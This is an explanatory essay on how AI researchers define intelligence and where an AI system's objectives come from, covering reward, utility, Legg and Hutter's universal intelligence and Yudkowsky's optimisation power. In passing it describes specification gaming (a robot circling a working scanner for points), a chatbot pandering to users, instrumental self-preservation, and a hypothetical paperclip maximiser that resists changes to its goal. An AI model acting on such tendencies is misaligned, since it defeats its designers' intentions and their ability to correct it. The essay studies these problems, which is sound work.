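# Definitions of intelligence as optimisation and the source of AI objectives

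## What objectives, rewards and goals are

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By this definition, a chess program is intelligent to the degree that it wins, and a route planner to the degree that it finds short routes. The definition leaves out where the goals come from. Their source looks easy to identify for a chess program, because a programmer wrote the rule for what counts as a win. It is harder to identify for a system that learned its behaviour from billions of examples, and harder still for a person, who picks up aims from evolution, parents, friends and reflection. Computer scientists and philosophers have long disputed whether a machine could have aims beyond those its makers gave it, and much of the dispute depends on what they mean by a few loosely used words.

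### Agents, utility and reward

Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, including humans, robots, corporations and even thermostats. The agent's environment is everything outside it, and supplies what it perceives. A policy is a rule that links each situation the agent might perceive to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. Policies range in size from a thermostat's, which fits on one line, to a large language model's, which takes up billions of numbers.

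To rank policies, somebody has to score their outcomes. Economists and decision theorists do this with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that higher numbers mean preferred outcomes. (A preference, in this usage, is just a disposition to choose one outcome over another. Whether it is the agent's own in some deeper sense is a further question.) Where the outcome of an action $a$ is uncertain, the theorist multiplies the utility $U$ of each possible outcome $o$ by its probability and adds up the results:

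$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

A rational agent, on this theory, takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a robot can carry ten parcels down a short corridor, with a one in ten chance of hitting something and delivering none, or eight parcels down a long corridor with no risk. If utility is the number of parcels that arrive, the short corridor scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the long one scores 8, so the robot takes the short one. If a collision instead counts as −100, because the robot might hit a person, the short corridor scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the robot takes the long one. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't determine whether a collision should count as 0 or −100.

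Russell traces this way of thinking back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. Its modern form comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One of the conditions is transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An agent can meet these conditions without storing any utilities, so saying that it "has a utility function" may mean only that its choices are consistent.

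Machine learning adds another number, the reward. In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error: it acts, it receives a number that scores what it did, and the learning procedure adjusts the policy so that actions which brought more reward become more likely. The designers write the reward function, the rule that fixes which number goes with which event. What the procedure tries to maximise is usually a running total in which later rewards count for less:

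$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 10. By convention, the calculation of rewards is treated as part of the environment, because an agent that could change its own rewards at will would have no task left.

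Choosing the reward takes some care. Designers normally reward a chess program for winning, not for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and still lose the game.

Utility is a property of outcomes, whether or not anyone measures them, while reward is a signal that arrives at a particular moment. A faulty sensor can trigger that signal even when the outcome never happened. Many researchers nonetheless assume the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas.

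### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of tax returns. People reliably fill them out to avoid trouble, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do so.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a goal is final or instrumental. Most people seem to value their own survival for its own sake. A machine might not, yet still act to keep itself running because, as Bostrom points out, an agent that still exists later can do more to achieve its final goal, whatever that is. Instrumental goals also change as an agent gains information. A delivery robot that learns a corridor is blocked drops the goal of reaching it and adopts another, without anyone having to tell it to. So a machine that adopts goals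 its makers never mentioned may still be pursuing only the final goals they gave it. The dispute about where goals come from is mostly about final goals.

### Five meanings of "the robot's goal"

Suppose a company builds a warehouse robot and wants it to deliver parcels undamaged to the right bay. This is the *designer's intention*, which is in the makers' heads and perhaps in a planning document. A learning procedure cannot use it in that form, so the makers write a measurable rule, the *specified objective*, that gives the robot one point whenever a scanner at any delivery bay reads a parcel's label. This rule also applies to cases the makers never pictured, such as a robot that wheels the same parcel past the scanner twice and gets two points.

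The *reward* is the stream of numbers that the robot actually receives. It comes from the rule but covers only what happened. If no parcel passes a scanner twice in six weeks of training, the robot never receives a number for a double scan, even though the rule specifies one. A loose cable that drops one point in twenty would also make the reward differ from what the rule specifies.

The *learned goal* is what the trained policy actually steers towards, in unfamiliar settings as well as familiar ones. For the robot, this might be delivered parcels or scans. If every scanner in the training hall stood under a green lamp, it might instead be parcels under green lamps, since pursuing any of the three would have earned the same points. The last term is the *instruction given in use*, such as a shift supervisor telling the robot to take forty parcels to bay 3. This instruction does not change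 the reward function, and the robot's makers may never have imagined it.

Now let the scanner at bay 3 be broken. The makers want the forty parcels at bay 3, and so does the supervisor. Under the specified objective that delivery is worth nothing, while a trip past the working scanner at bay 5 is worth forty points and a second lap makes it eighty. There may be no reward at all that morning, if the company switched off training when the robot left the factory. What happens depends on the learned goal, including whatever part instructions play in it. A robot that steers towards delivery goes to bay 3; one that steers towards scans goes to bay 5; the lamp-seeker goes wherever the lamps are. Someone who had watched all three only on ordinary mornings could not have told them apart. (The makers and the supervisor can part company too, for instance if the supervisor wants the parcels stacked against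 a fire door.)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, put the gap between intention and specification into symbols. They write $r^*$ for the designer's true preferences over outcomes and $\hat{r}$ for the proxy, the approximate stand-in that the agent optimises. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{o} \rho(o \mid \pi)\, \hat{r}(o)$$

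where $\rho(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the policy leads to outcome $o$. The designer judges the result by $r^*$. One of their examples is an agent that maintains a company's software, for which the proxy might be the number of unit tests passed, a unit test being a short automatic check on a piece of code. The company wants working software, and the count is only evidence of that. In their model the agent optimises $\hat{r}$ by assumption, which makes the specified objective and the learned goal one and the same. That is a fair thing to stipulate in a proof. In a real system somebody would have to check it.

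The same five things appear in chatbots and AI agents, though less neatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, describes how developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning. Some of the reward is for outputs that people prefer, and some is for correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming. Users then give the finished agent its goals, often in ordinary language. Marklund and colleagues explain that, for rewards that depend on human preferences, developers commonly fit a neural network to people's choices between alternatives and derive the reward function from the network. The designers don't write such an objective by hand, and specify it only in the sense that they choose the data and the method.

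AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave and call them "specifications" or "constitutions". These documents are mostly statements of intention in prose, and they become a specified objective only when developers turn them into scores.

*Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes a case in which the difference between what developers intended and what they measured did harm. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. The survey also cautions that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have. The warehouse robot was assumed, for convenience, to steer towards one thing, but a real system may have several tendencies that pull against each other, or nothing coherent enough to call a goal.

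### The standard model and the paperclip maximiser

Russell calls the usual way of making AI the standard model. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his shortest statement of it: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." For example, a route finder gets a cost for each road and a test for whether it has arrived, while a reinforcement learner gets a reward function and a discount factor. Control engineers who minimise cost functions and economists who maximise welfare work in the same way, so the approach is much older and more widespread than AI.

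Russell credits the standard model with most of the field's successes but calls it a mistake. Outside board games and laboratories, he argues, people can hardly ever state what they want completely and correctly, and a highly capable machine will pursue what they did state. The dangerous objectives will be ones "that we ourselves have inserted", he says, and there is no need to imagine a machine consciousness that generates its own. In his alternative, the machine pursues people's objectives while remaining uncertain what these are, and learns about them from what people do and say. Designers still decide what such a machine is for, but leave the details to be learned later. Russell's complaint is about the gap between what people intend and what they specify. It assumes that the machine will pursue the objective it was given, so it doesn't cover failures like the lamp-seeking robot's.

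The best-known illustration in this field is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains, whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

People disagree about how the machine got that goal. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, says many readers think someone told the machine to make paperclips, which would mean the specified objective was at fault. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he intended another lesson, that people gave the machine some other goal and its internal processes produced one that looks arbitrary from outside, in which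 case the specified objective might have had no flaws.

### What is in dispute

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is much easier to accept for what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, than for general intelligence, which they expect to include the ability to reflect on the goal and perhaps revise it.

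In the paperclip paper, Bostrom wrote that it would be up to the designers of a superintelligence to specify its original motivations. His 2012 paper makes the more guarded claim that observers can predict that an agent will pursue the goal its programmers set, if the programmers manage to engineer its goal system so that it stably does. That condition matters a great deal, because a rule and a stream of rewards come between the makers' intention and the warehouse robot's learned goal, and something can go wrong at each step.

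Bostrom observes that people have competing drives, desires, plans and ideals, and may have no top goal at all. They also take up causes that neither their parents nor their genes specified. This could be proof that an intelligent being may outgrow whatever first motivated it. It could also be a result of how evolution happened to build one species, in which case it may not apply well to machines that engineers build in other ways.

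## Intelligence measured by success at goals

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people get what they want. McCarthy left open which goals count and who sets them.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists McCarthy's phrase among some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Robert Sternberg describes intelligence as skill in "achieving whatever it is you want to attain", which may be good grades for one person and a career in basketball for another. Other definitions on the list refer to learning or knowledge and mention no goal. Legg and Hutter still found three recurring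 features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarised these as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This doesn't mention learning or understanding because an agent would need both to succeed so widely.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky thought the AI researchers' definitions were the useful ones and called the rest "mere black boxes containing human parts". A definition such as "the ability to understand" helps only people who can already recognise understanding, and recognising it in a machine is the hard part.

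Two of the definitions that, like McCarthy's, describe intelligence in terms of achieving goals are stated mathematically. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence uses a goal supplied by the tester, while Yudkowsky's optimisation power uses the agent's own goal.

### Universal intelligence, term by term

To test how well an agent achieves a goal, the tester must first convey the goal to it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) considered building the goal in, but then each agent could have only one. They also considered explaining it in words, but this doesn't work well even with a dog. They instead used rewards, as animal trainers do and as in reinforcement learning. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns the reward differs between environments, so the goal, in any interesting sense, is part of the environment.

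The first example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The player is the agent, written $\pi$, which turns the history into a choice of action. The coins and whoever pays out are the environment, written $\mu$, which turns the history and the latest action into an observation and a reward.

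Next they needed a measure of success. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how patient the judge is. A discount factor would settle the matter, but somebody would have to choose it, and with a factor of 0.95 an agent hardly plans beyond 20 rounds. Legg and Hutter avoid the choice by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Each environment then fixes for itself how much an early reward is worth against a late one, and the agent's success is simply its expected total:

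$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots\,]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward in the first round, $r_2$ the reward in the second, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value.

For the "wide range of environments", they take every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This includes environments that involve chance, such as coin tosses, and they argue that it also includes everything in known physics. They want the range this wide because skill at one task isn't enough to count as intelligence. If someone had changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would have been useless until its engineers modified it.

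There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, and the test-setter marks that as correct, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

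To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them; a long string of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, which they call the reference machine. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so the weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected total reward in every environment, times the weight, added up:

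$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of environments.

The weighting also limits the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers yes without hesitating, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. An environment with such a trap takes a longer program to specify than one without it, so it counts for less, and the sensible player does better on average.

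On this measure Deep Blue scores very low, since chess carries little weight and Deep Blue does nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher, and one that remembers two steps back scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer can run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they think our score might not be all that high, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

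### A worked example

A simple example with two environments shows how the sum behaves. In one game the agent earns reward by repeating its last action, and in the other by switching to a different one. Suppose the shortest program for the repeating game takes one bit and the shortest for the switching game takes two, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/4. Agent A specialises in the repeating game, and agent B is moderately good at both. Agent C could play both as well as B does, but it is indifferent to reward and uses its moves for something else.

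| Agent | Reward for repeating | Reward for switching | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

With the original weights, A gets 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.475 and B gets 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.45, so A ranks as more intelligent. But the weights came from one reference machine. Another universal computer might have a short instruction for "the opposite of last time" and need a longer program for "the same again". That would swap the weights, giving B 0.45 and A 0.275, though neither agent has changed.

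### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes $K$ by no more than the length of the translator. Still, a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter accepted that this might reverse the ranking of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

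Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect becomes when the choice of reference machine is unrestricted. Hutter was criticising his own measure. In one proof, they take any agent, including AIXI, and describe an environment in which that agent's first move leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and every other first move leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of all the weight. The agent now scores at most 0.01, however able it is, and any agent that opens with a different move scores at least 0.99.

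Conversely, they proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as one likes to the highest possible. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that prediction doesn't suffer in the same way. When the machine changes, a predictor that uses the same simplicity weights makes only a fixed number of extra mistakes, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed and can correct itself. But an agent that starts out convinced that a certain move leads to hell will never try it, and so never finds out that the move is harmless.

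The machines in these proofs are arguably rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural machine. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The physicist Markus Müller looked for a more principled answer by asking how likely universal machines are to imitate one another in the long run, and found that the calculation does not converge.

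Any reference machine a programmer would actually pick probably ranks agents as different as AIXI and a random button-pusher in the same order, but this may well not hold for agents as close as A and B. An environment's program includes the rule for its reward, so a goal that takes few bits to describe, such as "make this number large", counts for more than one that takes many, such as "bring up a child well". The definition allows an agent to have any goal, but the test favours some goals over others, and whoever picks the reference machine influences which.

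No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out $K$ in every case. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in a definition. They point out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, even though no finite set of tests could rule out every regularity. For a practical test, they suggest running the agent on a sample of randomly generated environments and replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already uses such a measure for letter puzzles, such as finding the next letter after a, d, g, j. It tests only prediction, because the test-taker's actions don't affect what comes next.

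### An able agent with other aims

Agent C scores 0.075, a sixth of B's score. Someone who saw only the score would take C for a poor player, and an agent that pressed buttons without understanding anything might well earn the same 0.1 in each game. The formula counts only reward, so it cannot distinguish an unintelligent agent from one with other aims.

The problem is clearer with an agent that actively avoids reward. Replacing every reward $r$ with $1 - r$ turns an agent that seeks the least reward into one that seeks the most, so, as Leike and Hutter observe, scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. The lowest scorer is an agent they call AIXI's twin sister, which is exactly as capable as AIXI but minimises reward instead of maximising it. Legg and Hutter allowed for such agents in passing when they ranked the random agent lowest "at least among those that are not actively trying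 to perform badly".

Psychologists who test animals face a similar difficulty. A rat that fails in a maze may be unable to find the way, may not have worked out that finding the way is the task, or may not be hungry. Stating the goal in words removes some of this ambiguity, and today's AI agents, unlike most machines of 2007, can take a goal in ordinary language. A tester could tell C to play for points. C would then know what the tester wanted, but might still not try to score them.

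Legg and Hutter's defence is that an agent with no objective, or no wish to use its intelligence, might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. That is reasonable for an agent that wants nothing, but C does want something and may pursue it with all of B's skill. This could have considerable consequences that the test would not have revealed in advance.

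They also concede that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that gives rewards based on the state of the environment. In people, they note, this system is internal and produces, for example, the pain of touching something hot. They made it part of the environment partly for convenience and partly for the usual reason that an agent shouldn't be able to set its own rewards. A separate goal system would allow for C's aims, but the tester would then have to find out what they were.

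Universal intelligence is poor evidence about where a machine's goals must come from, because in its test an outsider always supplies the goal.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure begins with the agent's own preferences. *Optimization* (2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost every other arrangement of those atoms would be a worse car, or no car at all. Whoever arranged them found one of the very small fraction of arrangements that are at least as good, and the measure expresses how small that fraction is.

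The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them. Count the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one that happened, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take the logarithm to base 2 with its sign reversed, which gives an answer in bits:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

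Suppose the warehouse robot can leave a parcel at any of eight bays, and leaves it at bay 3. If the robot ranks bay 3 second, two of the eight outcomes are at least as good, and the result scores $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits. The top-ranked bay would score 3 bits. If the robot ranks bay 3 last, all eight outcomes are at least as good and the result scores 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so at 20 bits that share is about one in a million.

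Agent C does better here. If it ends up with exactly the pattern of moves it prefers, it gets full credit, even if its tester would have ranked that pattern last.

Measuring optimisation in bits requires an observer to know the system's preference ranking already. The result of 30 coin tosses counts as 30 bits of optimisation if a mind wanted precisely that string of heads and tails, and as none otherwise. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) therefore treats a system as an optimiser only if guessing its preferences helps to predict what it will do next. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as can happen among competing genes, no ranking exists, and a system that cycles through the three isn't optimising anything.

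Even when the ranking is known, the measure doesn't isolate ability. A robot that likes six of the eight bays equally, and better than the other two, can score at most $-\log_2(6/8)$, about 0.4 bits, however capable it is, because most of the bays satisfy it equally well. The stakes don't affect the score either. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If its two positions are weighted equally, setting it correctly scores one bit.

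The measure also ignores how the agent reached its result. One reader of the post compared a searcher that can only climb a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a range. If both reach equally rare points in spaces of the same size, they score the same number of bits, though the second had the harder job. Yudkowsky answered that difficulty is a separate matter because it depends on who is searching, and a problem that one mind solves with a short calculation may be too hard for another. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that, if nobody counts the time or the number of attempts, the "best" method is usually to try everything.

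### Wealth, breadth and resources

The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, "which also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals". A rich person who knows nothing about building can pay to have a house built on a chosen spot in a chosen style, even though only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of bricks would meet that goal.

One reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because someone who buys a phone is using its engineers' brains. That is true of many purchases, but it doesn't make the buyer clever. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that presidents owe their power much more to the hundreds of millions of people who accept their government's authority than to the quality of their own brains, considered in isolation.

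Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. Under this definition, an agent has to hit small targets in many fields, including unfamiliar ones, while using few resources. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources the agent used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the agent.

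Breadth alone wouldn't answer Hanson, because money also works in many fields. Most of the answer comes from dividing by the resources used, which counts the money a rich person spends. The division also leads Yudkowsky to call evolution stupid by human standards, even though humans can't yet build a butterfly. Evolution needed a planet full of species and billions of years, while engineers get by with far less.

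The division is hard to do, though. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought he could probably build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle, on a desert island. His brain is the same in both places, so a fair comparison would have to measure the workshop, the scrap and the internet's accumulated knowledge in a common unit. Taken literally, the ratio also gives odd results. An agent that produces 20 bits using 10 units of resources scores 2, while one that produces 10 bits using 1 unit scores 10, even though the first hit a target about a thousand times smaller.

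Legg and Hutter reject putting resource limits into the definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil includes them when he defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter call the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent faces them anyway and the definition needn't mention them. If someone found a way round them and built extremely powerful machines, it would be strange to deny that these were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, they count a gigantic table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it succeeds across a wide range of environments, however wasteful it is. They consider efficiency useful to measure, but as a separate property.

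They seem to be right about ordinary usage, and the rat is a good example. They can also leave resources out because their measure largely avoids Hanson's objection. Any money in a test environment is available to whichever agent takes the test, so a rich agent has no advantage over a poor one. Yudkowsky's measure is based on what happened in the world, where agents start from very different positions, so it needs some correction for what they started with. When judging danger, however, he uses the uncorrected figure, because a machine that can steer the world towards outcomes it ranks highly may do great harm regardless of the resources it uses.

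The correction also runs into difficulty because, as a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* points out, something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else the agent wants. An agent that cares only about finishing before noon treats minutes as a resource but not money. Agent C can throw away points without giving up anything it wants. An observer who doesn't know an agent's ultimate goal therefore can't add up the resources it spends any better than its successes.

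### What would have happened anyway

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they seldom are. If the warehouse floor slopes towards bay 3, a parcel may end up there without any help. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews measures that start from a default distribution, the probabilities of the various outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The score becomes

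$$OP(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

If the slope of the floor gives the robot's two favourite bays a combined default probability of 1/2, delivering the parcel to the second favourite counts as 1 bit instead of 2. If the floor slopes the other way and the probability is 1/1,024, the same delivery counts as 10 bits.

This is an improvement, but somebody has to supply the probabilities. A commenter on the post compared getting a taco in Berkeley, California, with getting one in a desert. The person and the craving are the same, but the default probability of success is vastly different. Estimating that difference requires knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which the commenter thought was close to what the measure was meant to reveal. The score also depends on someone's beliefs about what would happen by default, and two observers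 may disagree about that without either being wrong about the agent.

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes is impressive if it is nearly as good as the best, and much less so if it is barely better than the worst. Utilities would supply this information, but multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change its choices, so it shouldn't change a sound measure either. One proposal links utility to the length of a coded message, but multiplying the utilities by ten then multiplies the number of bits by ten. Another measures utility from the worst possible outcome, so an imaginary catastrophe with no chance of happening can change the score. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does not settle on a measure.

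### Bottle caps and basins

All these measures are based only on a system's results. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) argues that results are not enough. Filan, an AI safety researcher, worried that engineers might unknowingly train a system that carries out an optimisation of its own, and he wanted a definition that somebody could check by reading the program before running it. He argues against the idea that a system optimises for something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or acted randomly.

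A bottle cap passes that test, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. Yet the cap is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay in the bottle, and it doesn't try out ways to keep it there. Filan admits that Yudkowsky's version can exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than anything about preferences. He therefore adds a more complicated example, his liver. If it stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would fall sharply, but it would still be wrong to describe the liver as optimising his bank balance. Filan suggests looking at the algorithm inside a system instead. For example, a procedure that improves its result a little at every step is an optimiser because of how it works. In a later review of the post, he said he knew of no definition that did this in general.

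The test also misses some cases of optimisation, as Filan noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose one robot carries a parcel to bay 3 while a second stands by, ready to carry it if the first breaks down. The parcel would have arrived anyway, so under the test the first robot optimised nothing, although it steered the parcel the whole way.

An ordinary bottle cap stays on until someone twists it off, but a reader of the bottle cap post imagined a superintelligent cap, with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on, that would resist almost anything people tried. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases a definition on this kind of robustness. It defines an optimising system as a physical process that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" from a wide range of starting points, called the basin, and keeps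 doing so when disturbed along the way. The ordinary cap no longer qualifies, because an empty bottle with a cap on doesn't fill up, and if someone takes the cap off and tips the water out, the water doesn't come back. A growing tree does qualify, because it still tends towards being a full-grown tree if someone cuts off a branch or changes the soil, within limits.

Flint treats the tree and its soil, or the builder and the house, as a single system and asks where it is heading, rather than separating an agent from the thing it optimises. An observer doesn't need to know anyone's preferences to find the target, and can instead disturb the system and watch where it settles. This definition is broad enough to include a ball in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after a push. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, accepts this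 consequence in *Defining optimization* and regards agents as the more interesting class of optimisers. The group also reports that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and still lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases.

By Flint's definition, a system can easily have a target that no designer gave it. The tree and the ball both have one, though few people would say that the ball wants to be at the bottom of the bowl.

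## Definitions of intelligence that do not start from a given goal

Some researchers define intelligence by how well a system learns, adapts or predicts, without mentioning a goal. One reason to leave the goal out is that a tree and a ball in a bowl can both have a target, so having a target can't be what makes something intelligent. If these researchers are right, a machine might be highly intelligent and have no aims, and nobody would need to ask who gave it its aims. However, a learner has to learn something in particular, and whoever picks the tasks may be supplying a goal indirectly.

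### Learning new skills

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how hard it was to carry that practice over to the new task. If two programs with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled at the game, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

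*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) doubts that Chollet's definition matches what people mean by "intelligence". Children learn some things faster than adults, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Learning speed is also hard to express as a single number, because one student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast. Chen also reads Chollet as assuming unlimited data and computing power, which is hard to reconcile with a definition under which needing more practice makes a learner less intelligent.

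Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take Chollet's idea further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. A system has this if it can learn to beat people at anything they can do, and can also learn to do useful things that people can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns.

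Goldfeder and colleagues start from human limits, arguing that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but he plays poorly compared with programs that are no longer hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that brains are extremely general, since they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Because these resources are limited, they also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. A system that has to fold both proteins and laundry probably won't fold proteins as well as one that only folds proteins.

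They reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They base this on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no single learning method works best on every problem. But that theorem assumes all problems are weighted equally, whereas Legg and Hutter weight them unequally. A measure can also be useful even if no system can achieve the maximum score.

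Their own definition depends on the word "useful", which they include to rule out an infinite number of pointless tasks. They don't define the word, but mention economic value and social agreement as candidates, and think the choice makes little difference to their argument. However, the choice can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system learns protein folding in 2 days and laundry in 10, while another takes 5 days over each. With equal weights, the first system averages 6 days and the second 5, so the second ranks higher. If protein folding counts three times as much as laundry, the averages become 4 and 5 days, and the first ranks higher.

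Chollet's "scope of tasks" raises the same problem, because every task has its own standard of success and somebody has to choose the tasks. Chollet would choose human tasks and measure progress against human intelligence. Both definitions do, however, leave out the system's own goals. They rank a system by what it can learn when someone sets it a task, and don't describe what it would do without one.

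### Adapting with too little knowledge

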